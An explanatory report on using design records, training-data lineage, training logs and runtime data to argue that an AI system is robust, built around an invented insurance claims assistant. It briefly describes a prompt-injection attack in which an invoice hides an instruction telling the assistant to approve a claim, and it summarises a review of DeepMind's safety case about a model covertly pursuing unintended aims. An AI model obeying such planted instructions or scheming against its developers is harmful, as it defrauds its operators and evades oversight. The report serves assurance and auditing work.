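# Using development records and runtime data as evidence that an AI system is robust

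## What robustness is and how records can support confidence in it

The robustness of an AI system is the degree to which it keeps performing acceptably when its inputs are unusual, its conditions change, one of its parts fails or someone attacks it. Nobody can determine this just by inspecting the finished model, so people who judge it, such as the engineers who maintain the system or an outside auditor, rely largely on development records and runtime records. Development records are anything the builders kept from designing, training or testing the system, such as decisions, datasets, settings, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and test results. Runtime records are data from the system in operation, such as its inputs, outputs, calls to other software, the versions in use and errors.

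NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide that the US standards institute is now revising, follows an international standard in defining a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that the system should also keep potential harm to people small in settings nobody foresaw. The guide defines accuracy as closeness to the true answer, reliability as performance without failure for a given time under given conditions, and resilience as the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. A system can be accurate and reliable under the conditions its builders expected and still go wrong when those conditions change.

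A hypothetical example, with invented figures, illustrates the differences. An insurer takes an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the insurer's own material to make a claims assistant. The assistant handles 20,000 claims a week and can issue payments. The insurer wants at most one wrong payment per 1,000 claims, or 20 a week.

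### The main kinds of robustness

Natural variation is the ordinary messiness of inputs. One claimant writes "burst pipe", another writes that water came through the ceiling, and a third sends a blurred photograph. A robust assistant reaches the same correct decision in all three cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built and tested on and those it now receives. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, as when a storm raises the share of flood claims. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when fraud becomes more common but fraudulent claims look the same as before. In concept drift, the relation between input and answer changes. If the insurer rewrites its policy terms, a claim that was payable in March may not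 be payable in April, and a check on the inputs alone will not detect the change.

Faults are failures in the parts around the model. For example, the policy database may time out, or the payment service may return a garbled reply. The usual remedy is to try again, but if a payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, an assistant that retries it may pay the claimant twice.

In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the input to make the system err, for instance by hiding an instruction in the text of an attached invoice that tells the system to approve the claim. Any statement about robustness to attack needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do.

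Much of the literature uses a coarser division. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes two broad categories, adversarial and natural robustness, and treats the second as another name for robustness to distribution shift. But these categories overlap. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) points out that an attacker can cause a distribution shift on purpose, as a fraud ring would if it flooded the insurer with a new type of claim. The finer division is useful mainly because the evidence differs for each kind of robustness. Past claims are a fair guide to how people phrase things, but a poor guide to what a fraudster will try next, since the fraudster can adapt to whatever the insurer has already blocked.

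Strength of one kind also says little about strength of another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set simulates a customer-service desk where the model issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers made software tools fail with a probability of 20%, renamed and reformatted data fields, and reworded each task five ways. They scored each kind of robustness as a ratio:

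robustness = accuracy under the disturbance ÷ accuracy without it, capped at 1

Most models scored close to the maximum on faults and reformatting, though the researchers caution that they tried only some of the changes a deployed system meets. The models differed widely on rewording, and the newest ones generally improved only modestly. The study excluded attacks, so its scores don't measure how a model would handle the doctored invoice.

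The ratio is more useful for comparing models than for the insurer. Suppose the assistant handles 999 of 1,000 claims correctly in their original wording and 997 when someone rewords them, and every error is a wrong payment. The robustness score is high, at 0.998, even though wrong payments have tripled and the assistant has exceeded its limit.

### Why a test score alone is weak evidence

A score covers only the tested conditions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that keeps its accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated severity. That result does not show how the classifier performs in fog or on blurred pictures. A robustness claim therefore has to name the system, its expected behaviour, the conditions, and the acceptable level of performance.

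The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by a US expert committee, explains why engineers cannot interpolate between software tests as they do between physical ones. Physical quantities vary smoothly, so a few sample points support wide inferences (a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine), but software gives no assurance of such smoothness. Learned systems are, if anything, worse, because they can behave as expected on one input and fail on a very similar one, as Turri, Dzombak and colleagues observe in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022). *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of US researchers, lists among the limits of testing the lack of adequate measures of how much a test has covered. It adds that much work on robustness to attack assumes narrow and artificial threat models.

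Even unchanged software can fail when its environment changes. The National Research Council cites guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket. When engineers reused it in Ariane 5, the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

The law does not specify which conditions to test. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. The Act also encourages benchmarks, but according to *Lost in Vagueness* it leaves open what makes a benchmark appropriate and who should maintain it.

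The test itself may also be wrong. An earlier audit of the customer-service benchmark had found errors, including faulty reference answers, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26, and measured accuracy rose markedly across the models. The problem could not have been detected from the old scores alone. Even a sound test can miss important problems. OpenAI released a faulty update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and later said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that a small trial with users had seemed favourable.

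A score also applies only to the version of the system tested, which includes its data and hardware as well as the model. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence laboratory, advises retesting after every change to data, algorithm or hardware. It warns that the hardware that runs a model in service often differs from the hardware that trained it, and may store numbers less precisely.

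Two incidents at the AI company Anthropic show that faults outside the model can make an AI system perform worse. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of its model Claude, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal user feedback, and the company conceded, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that its evaluations had not captured the degradation. The following spring, users of its programming tool Claude Code complained for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes these complaints to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, each of which reached a different share of the traffic on its own schedule. The version of the claims assistant therefore includes the insurer's instructions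 to the model, the code that connects the model to the payment service, and the software and hardware that run it, since any of these can change while the model file stays identical.

### What a record can do

A record can identify what the insurer built. For the assistant, this means a list of the exact base model, fine-tuning data, instructions and connecting software, with a hash for each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Without such a list, a test score can't be tied to a specific system. The insurer's list will have a gap, though, because the insurer did not train the base model and may know little about its training data. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that an audit name such external components and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

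A record can also show under what conditions a test result holds. Suppose the insurer tested the assistant on 2,000 claims and kept the claims, the settings, the answer key and the scoring rule. If a reviewer finds that every claim was typed and in English, they know that the score supports no conclusion about dictated claims or claims in Polish. Records of where the training data came from help earlier, when testers choose what to test. Turri and colleagues warn that testers without access to these records may not know which weaknesses and rare cases to probe.

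Some records reveal a fault outright. If the same claims appear in both the training data and the test set, a reviewer can tell that the test score is suspect without running the assistant. Two payments under one claim number in the operating log are equally clear evidence of a fault. Finding no fault in the records is much weaker evidence that none exists. A search that finds no duplicates may have missed some, or there may be some in records it didn't cover. Dstl suggests that assessors who find no negative evidence at all have probably not looked hard enough.

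Finally, runtime records make it possible to count failures in use. This count is the most direct evidence of whether the system meets the insurer's limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 claims, because it concerns real claims and the system as it actually ran. But a payment log doesn't show which payments were wrong. Identifying them requires ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge an output. *Science of Safe AI* names the absence of ground truth as the limitation of runtime monitors, the software that checks a system while it operates. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a claimant who received too much money has little reason to complain. This gap matters for the insurer because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models in the customer-service tests of Rabanser and colleagues.

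Practitioners broadly accept that audits need such records. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for robustness audits, including data provenance and logging, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The researchers have not yet evaluated whether the requirements work in real audits.

### Why careful work is not a measurement

Much of a development file records how people did the work, such as who reviewed the design, which checklist the data team followed, and when a manager signed the release. Dstl calls confidence drawn from this material process-based assurance and distinguishes it from product-based assurance, which comes from examining the finished item. A full assurance case, the structured argument that links a claim to its evidence, generally uses both.

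Evidence of how a system was developed cannot replace evidence of how it performs. An insurer could hold genuine minutes of every design review and a complete data-cleaning log while its AI assistant pays five claims in every 1,000 wrongly. The National Research Council explains why manufacturers can rely on process evidence in a way that software developers cannot. A factory makes large numbers of identical items, so testing a sample shows how well the process works, which gives grounds for trusting the untested items. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice, and the committee concluded that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software.

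But the same committee thought that the excellent record of aircraft software was probably due in large part to a culture of meticulous attention, which the industry's process standards encouraged. So good process may well make good software more likely. It does not supply a failure rate for a particular system, and an insurer that wants to know whether the rate is under one in 1,000 has to measure it. Process records are indispensable for showing that the software in the field is the software that someone tested, so that the measurement applies to it.

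### Where the practice came from

The practice of arguing from evidence comes from safety engineering. In 2007 the National Research Council described an explicit safety case as a usual requirement in that field and called for the same in software, with the burden of proof on the developer. It also warned that assembling the case after development is largely complete would cost too much to be practical, so developers have to keep auditable records at each step. Software supply-chain security, which tries to stop anyone from secretly adding altered components to a product, contributed hashes, signed statements and lists of parts. Experiment tracking came from machine-learning teams, who log the data, settings and results of each training run so they can compare and repeat runs.

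About 70 people from agencies, universities and companies discussed several of these concerns at a US workshop on 20–21 June 2023. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing, held it with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. NITRD's workshop report, *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering*, calls for engineers to use technical models (descriptions of a design, not AI models) and analyses of a system as "engineering evidence", and it calls managing that evidence an essential cultural shift. It also raises the concern that AI models are growing faster than the methods for verifying them, so a method may be inadequate from the start.

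The NITRD report records participants' opinions and offers no measurements, but *Science of Safe AI* (February 2025) presents a similar view. According to the paper, formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, gives real guarantees but has serious trouble with scale. The paper also describes a second obstacle, which faster computers would not remove. Many of the properties people care about, such as "this claim deserves payment", depend on meaning and have no mathematical form to prove.

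## Stating the claim and recording the design decisions behind it

The insurer cannot prove that its assistant pays the right claims, so it has to argue this from evidence, and the argument must start from a precise claim about the assistant. "At most one wrong payment per 1,000 claims" is ambiguous, because it could refer to claims received or claims paid. If the assistant pays half of the 20,000 claims it receives in a week, 20 wrong payments are one in 1,000 claims received but one in 500 claims paid. An assistant that refused every claim would meet the limit, so the insurer also needs a limit on wrongful refusals.

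A checkable version of the claim might read: "In any four-week period, release 3 of the assistant, handling typed English claims under household policies, with or without photographs, pays the wrong person, pays the wrong amount or pays twice on at most one in 1,000 claims received." For each phrase, the insurer asks what would show it to be false and which record would contain that information. To check "release 3", it needs a list of files. For "typed English claims under household policies", it needs a count of what actually arrives. For "the wrong amount", it needs the policy wording in force on the day and a person who has re-examined the payment. The insurer cannot recover some of these records later, since by December the testers may not remember which policy wording they used in March.

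### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case sets out this reasoning as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. The argument explains why narrower sub-claims would together establish the main one. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team keeps splitting claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a log.

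A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by the part of the case they challenge. Suppose the insurer argues that the assistant meets the limit because it made very few errors on 2,000 past insurance claims. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the insurer's claim is false, such as staff re-examining last week's payments and finding 40 wrong ones. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as mistakes in the answer key. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. For example, the test may have been sound, but the people who wrote those past insurance claims did not know that a language model would read them. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because every document in the file may be correct.

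The team then has to investigate the defeater and, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), either refute it with evidence or accept it and change the argument or the system. Some doubts remain even then, and someone with the authority to accept the leftover risk has to do so.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out which records to produce while building a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and 17 activities. At the end of each stage, the team uses the records it has just made to fill in a template argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, gives the total as 34 records.

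The method covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly models that learn from labelled examples before release. The claims assistant is an imperfect fit, because the insurer can't produce the data and training records for the base model.

In the first stage, scoping, the team describes the system, its environment and the component's role, then decides how much of the system's safety requirement the component has to meet. If the payment service blocks a second payment under the same claim number, the model needs to do less to prevent duplicates. Human checking can also reduce what the model has to do, though Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. AMLAS takes the system-level requirement as given, so if one in 1,000 is the wrong limit, the later stages may never reveal it.

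In the second stage, the team turns its share of the requirement into measurable requirements for the model. For a self-driving car, "identify pedestrians" becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. The team must write requirements for robustness as well as for ordinary performance. Errors needn't all count equally, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. The insurer might want a stricter limit for large payments. Hawkins and colleagues admit that a complete set of requirements is very hard to write for an open-ended setting.

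Requirements for the data come third. They cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, four headings that draw on an earlier survey, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). The number of combinations needed for completeness grows quickly. In the AMLAS example of a road-sign reader, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Few teams could collect data for them all, so they record which combinations are missing and why they can tolerate the gaps. They also keep three separate datasets: one to build the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which the developers never see. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

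The fourth stage, training, produces a development log of the main choices and the reasons for them. The log should also show how many variants the team tried. In the fifth stage, verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers carry out at least one test or proof for every requirement. They also log how they kept the verification data from the developers.

The sixth stage is deployment. The team tests the whole system on realistic scenarios, lists the errors it expects and the response to each, and arranges to monitor the assumptions it made earlier. AMLAS gives the least guidance on this stage. Its template includes a claim that the component continues to meet its requirements in operation, but the guidance refers readers elsewhere for the supporting argument and evidence. This is a serious gap for the insurer, whose most direct evidence will be payments to real claimants.

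*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. This suggests that engineers find AMLAS workable, but it doesn't suggest that their systems fail less often.

### The MITRE framework and its assurance plan

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole system and its life in service. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked in the US Defense Department's AI office, wrote it for the department. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, also contributed. Every system gets the same top-level claim: within its defined scope, and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The developers supply the sub-claims.

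The work has three phases. To prepare for assurance, the developers document the system and its foreseeable misuse, state the claims, and agree on what evidence would count and who will review it. To establish assurance, they assess the system, fix what they find, check the fixes, and repeat until the people responsible accept the case. To maintain it, they monitor the system, control its versions, deal with incidents, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. If the insurer stops monitoring, it can no longer rely on the case, even if the launch tests were good.

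The assurance plan is the document that organises all this. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, MITRE's own earlier account of the process, list 13 items for it, in three groups:

- Managing the work: the assurance activities, their resources and timelines, the people responsible, and the organisation's AI policies.
- Describing the system: the problem it addresses and its expected uses, testable requirements with the reasons for them, and a risk assessment.
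- Keeping it assured: procedures for sharing information, controlling versions, making changes, tracking issues, monitoring, and testing.

The procedure for changes deserves particular care because it defines in advance which changes require the team to test again. A new base model should require retesting, and so should a new edition of the policy wording, even if the software stays the same.

The framework sets no required level of performance and leaves the choice of methods to the developer, so two insurers could follow it faithfully and produce evidence of very different strength. Kapusta and colleagues concede that practical use needs more detail.

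### What a design-decision record should hold

AMLAS and the MITRE framework both rely on people writing down decisions as they make them. Shared documents can hold the information a reviewer needs about the whole project, namely the operating domain, requirements, hazards and attackers the team expects. The operating-domain statement should be specific enough for a clerk to tell which incoming claims fall inside the domain. For the assistant, it should give the policy types, languages, file formats, largest amount and expected share of each claim type. The description of attackers supplies the threat model for the tests. A claimant who can edit an invoice poses a different threat from an employee who can edit the assistant's instructions.

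Each decision then gets its own entry. An invented one for the assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The assistant may pay claims of up to £2,000 without human approval |
| Operating domain | Typed English claims under household policies |
| Requirement | At most one wrong payment per 1,000 claims |
| Hazard | A claimant splits one loss into several small claims |
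| Expected attacker | A repair firm that finds the £2,000 threshold by trial and error |
| Options rejected | Staff review every claim (1,000 hours a week, at three minutes each); a £500 threshold (most claims would still go to staff) |
| Assumption | Fewer than 2% of claimants file again within 30 days |
| Date and owner | 3 March 2026, head of claims |

After launch, the assumption is the most useful entry because the insurer can check it against the operating log. If 5% of claimants start filing again within a month, the head of claims has to reconsider the threshold. A reviewer can see from the rejected options that the insurer knew about a safer arrangement and turned it down because of the cost. Without that entry, the reviewer couldn't tell whether anyone had thought of it.

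A Google DeepMind safety case lacked such information, which made it harder to review. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also the tools and memory around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The safety case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition before they could assess it.

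Design records show what people considered and when. If the hazard list from March includes split claims but the test set contains none, a reviewer can find the gap without running the assistant. If the list omits them, the reviewer knows that any test of split claims was accidental. The records also show what a test was meant to cover, which makes it harder to redefine success after the results are in. They do not show how the system behaves. A design document may state that the assistant ignores instructions hidden in invoices, but someone has to send it such an invoice to find out whether it does.

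### Breaking the limit into sub-claims

The sub-claims have to add up to the main claim. If the insurer allowed one wrong payment per 1,000 claims for each of four causes, the assistant could stay within all four limits and still make 80 wrong payments a week. The insurer therefore divides its weekly allowance of 20 into 12 for honest claims that the assistant misjudges, five for successful fraud, one for duplicate payments and two for unforeseen causes. The last figure is a guess, and the insurer should label it as a guess in the record.

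The allowance for honest claims also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose the assistant misjudges one in 4,000 claims without photographs and one in 500 with them. In a normal week, 16,000 claims arrive without photographs and 4,000 with them:

16,000 ÷ 4,000 + 4,000 ÷ 500 = 4 + 8 = 12 wrong payments

After a storm, the number with photographs doubles while the total stays the same:

12,000 ÷ 4,000 + 8,000 ÷ 500 = 3 + 16 = 19 wrong payments

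The assistant is no worse at either type of claim, but it has far exceeded its allowance of 12. The expected mix is therefore an assumption of the case and needs its own sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Record it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misjudges at most 12 honest claims a week | Results on claims the developers never saw, with the answer key; a weekly sample of payments that staff re-examine | The answer key follows an old policy wording |
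| At most a fifth of claims include photographs | Weekly count of claims by type | A storm raises the share to two-fifths |
| Fraud succeeds at most five times a week | Description of expected attackers; results of attack tests; confirmed fraud cases | Fraudsters succeed with a method the testers never tried |
| The system pays at most one claim a week twice | Test in which payment confirmations go missing; payment log | Retries carry a new reference number, so the payment service does not block them |
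| Claims outside the operating domain go to staff | Operating-domain statement; log of where each claim went | The assistant has paid a claim written in Polish |
| Staff can recognise a wrong payment | Two claims handlers' separate judgements of the same payments | The handlers disagree on one payment in 100 |
| The release in service is the one the insurer tested | Lists of files and hashes for both | A hash differs |

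Several of the other sub-claims depend on the one about staff, which is easy to forget. Handlers who disagree on one payment in 100 can't confirm an error rate of one in 1,000. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled eye scans first by majority vote and then by adjudication. Changing the labels alone cut the model's measured errors by 30%.

Even if every sub-claim holds, the main claim can fail because the list of causes may be incomplete. For example, the table does not include an employee who diverts payments to another account.

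### Confirmation bias and paperwork

In 2006 Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, judged the safety case "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". In his report, he also blamed the use of safety cases for a "culture of paper safety", according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

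Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of the method, argues that it invites confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped write AMLAS, accept that the criticism is credible but reject another common objection, that teams only ever write the case at the end of development.

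In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly concern whether a finished model is safe to release. They contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft's safety rests on engineering decisions throughout its development and testing is only one step. They argue that a safety case should include the design decisions and begin with them. Starting early makes the case more likely to influence the design, but the team can still be biased in its own favour.

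One reply to the charge of bias is to require a systematic search for defeaters, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observed that this search still had no standard structure, and sorted known defeaters into seven categories as a first step. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a form for recording each defeater's source, the reasoning behind it, its assumptions, date and status, and the risk that remains after any remedy.

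Gohar and colleagues' worked example is a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument depended on the sensors compensating for one another's errors, but combining badly calibrated sensors amplified their shared errors. The form helps because it requires this sort of detail. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A form can't prevent that, and they haven't yet tested theirs in user studies.

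Independent review addresses the conflict of interest more directly. Barrett and colleagues, the six reviewers of the DeepMind case, spent about four person-months trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They built "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the original. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and had inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012, without anyone hiding anything, after a faulty software release sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes. They could make this objection because DeepMind had written the assumption down and published it.

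Reviewers who set out to find faults have the opposite bias, and the gaps they found in the argument do not show that Gemini was dangerous. One reviewer, Bloomfield, also co-wrote the method that the review recommends. The Knight Capital example is still valid, whoever raised it. The work required may be the greater obstacle, since a single round of comments took four person-months, with little input from DeepMind.

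Automatic updating is a remedy for paperwork that no longer matches the system. *AssuranceOps*, by DNV, a company that sells assurance services, describes how assurance cases go out of date when people maintain them by hand. It proposes linking the case to the software that trains and releases models, so that each release prompts a check of the affected claims and evidence. Jöckel and colleagues built a similar tool that stores the model and data versions with each piece of evidence. They demonstrated it only on finding mislabelled pictures of traffic signs.

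Such tools need evidence with clear labels, which much of it lacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that many types of safety case do not specify how independent or recent the evidence is, what it covers, or how it links to the claims. If those details are recorded, a script can mark the March test results as out of date on the day the insurer installs a new model. The script can't check whether the £2,000 threshold still makes sense, so the head of claims has to review it.

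## Recording the training data and the training run

A reviewer needs records of the data and the training run to learn what the insurer actually built, because design records show only what it meant to build. Suppose release 3 starts to overpay for water damage. The cause might be an out-of-date label, a changed setting, or a training job that restarted with the wrong file, and the reviewer can't tell which from the model file alone.

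### What to capture

The insurer fine-tunes the assistant on past claims that its staff have labelled with the correct decision. The training program processes these claims in small batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. A random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, helps determine the order of the claims.

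| What to keep | Why it matters for robustness |
|---|---|
| The exact version of each dataset, every filter, and a count of what each filter removed | A filter that drops short or misspelt claims leaves the assistant with no practice on them |
| Labelling rules, and who labelled what | Labels that follow an old policy wording teach the assistant to pay wrongly |
| Code and settings | Without them, nobody can tell what changed between a good release and a bad one |
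| Random seeds and data order | They help to show how far a good result depended on luck |
| Software versions and hardware | The same job can produce a different model on different chips |
| Checkpoints | Engineers can test them in turn to find when a fault appeared |
| Loss curves | A sudden jump can be a sign of bad data or a broken job |
| Interruptions and manual changes, with reasons | Someone may have skipped data or switched off a safeguard |

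The list should include labelling rules because, as Ashmore and colleagues observe, the training data encode the requirements for the model. If the labelling guide classed slow leaks as payable, the assistant will learn to pay for them, even if the requirements document excludes them.

A filter's rule matters as much as the amount of data it removes. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for a large language model from Marin, a project that trains models in public. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing duplicates cut 2.13 trillion tokens. A second filter checked for leaked benchmark answers by searching for exact matches of 13 words in a row, and removed another 13.66 billion tokens. Because Held gives the rule, readers can see what it would miss, such as a reworded test question.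 The insurer has a similar problem if a claimant sent two letters about one loss and one went into the training data and the other into the test set.

### Data lineage as a graph

Data lineage is the chain of steps that connects a finished file to the files it came from. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, represents it as a graph with three types of node. Entities are things such as files, activities are processes such as training jobs, and agents are the people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility for them. The links record which activity used or generated an entity, and which agent was responsible.

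The insurer's graph might run as follows, with invented numbers:

- **Labelling** used 60,000 past claims and version 4 of the labelling guide, and generated the labelled claims. Twelve claims handlers did the work on behalf of the head of claims.
- **Filtering** used the labelled claims and a script. It removed 6,000 claims and generated a training set of 52,000 and a test set of 2,000. A data engineer was responsible.
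- **Fine-tuning** used the training set, a settings file and the downloaded base model, and generated the fine-tuned model. A machine-learning engineer was responsible.
- **Packaging** used the fine-tuned model, its instructions and the code that connects it to the payment service, and generated release 3. The same engineer was responsible.

If release 3 overpays for slow leaks, a reviewer can follow the links back to version 4 of the guide. If the guide turns out to be wrong, the insurer can use the same links to list every other model trained on those labels.

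An entity in this model has some fixed aspects, so a policy database that staff edit every day is awkward to include. The insurer should save and hash the copy it used.

The links can also suggest that data shaped a model when it did not. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it. The painter used the paint while producing the painting, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a training job might open a file of Polish claims but never sample from it. A graph built from file access alone would then suggest that the assistant was trained on Polish claims. To check, the reviewer needs a log of the claims that the job sampled.

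The insurer's graph stops at the base model, for which the insurer can record only the publisher, the download date and the hash. Such gaps are common. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The insurer should enter "unknown" in the graph instead of leaving the space blank, because the gap affects what it has to test. For example, it can't rule out that the base model learned an old edition of the policy wording from the insurer's website.

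Even published lineage can be wrong. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its OLMo models with their data, code and checkpoints. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the main release of the smallest OLMo 2 model had a different hash from the final checkpoint of the run that, according to the documentation, produced it. The mismatch doesn't show which file was wrong, but it may help explain a difference in performance at the start of the next training stage. The two larger models in the study have a more complicated lineage because Ai2 made each by merging several runs. A graph can represent a model with several parents better than a simple list of steps can.

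### What the tools record and what they miss

Several kinds of tool collect parts of this record. They differ mainly in how much they capture without anyone's help.

| Kind of tool | What it captures automatically | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker (MLflow, Weights & Biases) | Run times, usually the code version, and the settings and loss values that the training script or a connected library sends it | Why someone changed a setting; the contents of the data, unless the team registers them |
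| Data versioning (DVC) | A hash of each file that the team has put under its control | Files nobody added; whether the contents are correct |
| Pipeline metadata store (such as Google's ML Metadata) | The inputs and outputs of each step in a connected pipeline, which form a lineage graph | Work outside the pipeline, such as edits to a spreadsheet |
| Dataset format (Croissant) | Nothing during training; a publisher or hosting site uses it to describe a dataset's source, licence, files and fields | The training run and any later changes to a local copy |

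The insurer would probably need at least a tracker and data versioning. It could use Croissant to describe its claims data to an outside auditor in a form that software can read.

A mistake at Marin shows why the record should cover the files a training job actually read. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model reports that a bundle of mathematics data contained test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. The team changed its code to drop the file containing the questions, but the computing cluster had already stored a copy of the old bundle, and the training job used that copy. A reviewer who had only the code version would have concluded that the test questions were gone. Comparing the hash of the stored copy with that of a clean one would have exposed the error.

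Leaked test questions usually raise a score, but here they seem to have lowered it. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest model it was compared with. The leaked questions had a different format from the standard test, and training on them apparently made the standard format unfamiliar to the model. The team investigated because the result was so odd, and might have missed the leak if it had raised the score by three points.

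The team then repeated the last phase of training with different mathematics data, and the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The team had also changed how it shuffled the data, so the cleaner data may not account for all of the improvement.

None of the tools in the table can record on its own why someone made a choice. Marin has a low-effort solution. *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of Marin's experiments to a discussion page and a tracker report, and adds a one-line conclusion. The insurer could do the same for each fine-tuning run, including the failed ones.

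### What outsiders have learned from public training logs

Companies seldom publish the logs of large training runs. Meta was an early exception in 2022, when it published the logbook for its language model OPT-175B. Engineers used the logbook to note failures and restarts as they dealt with them.

Ai2 went further with the first OLMo. According to *OLMo* (2024), it released all the logged metrics and more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps (one step is one batch and the adjustment after it). It also released tools for looking up the data used at each step. An outsider who notices that a new behaviour appeared between two checkpoints can therefore inspect the text the model was trained on in between. *Olmo 3* (2025) also provides the settings for each stage of training and curves for the first stage.

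The Marin 32B retrospective is more useful for learning how a run goes wrong. Training began on four groups of Google's TPU chips, which Google could reclaim at any time. When one group became unavailable, the team cut the batch size from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680 so that the batch would divide evenly among the remaining three. The team later moved the job to an older type of chip and restored the original batch size.

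The loss jumped more often than it had in a smaller model, although at first it recovered quickly. The Marin team found that unusually large updates to the parameters always came before the other warning signs. At about step 56,400 it tightened an existing limit, and at about step 72,200 it added a safeguard that shrank large updates. Someone then accidentally switched this safeguard off for a few thousand steps, which the team thinks may have made the instability worse.

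By step 80,000 the jumps had become unavoidable. The team tried rebuilding the stored state of the optimiser, the program that updates the parameters, and then tried a different optimiser, but neither worked. It then changed the model's architecture and restarted from the parameters saved at step 80,000, and the jumps disappeared.

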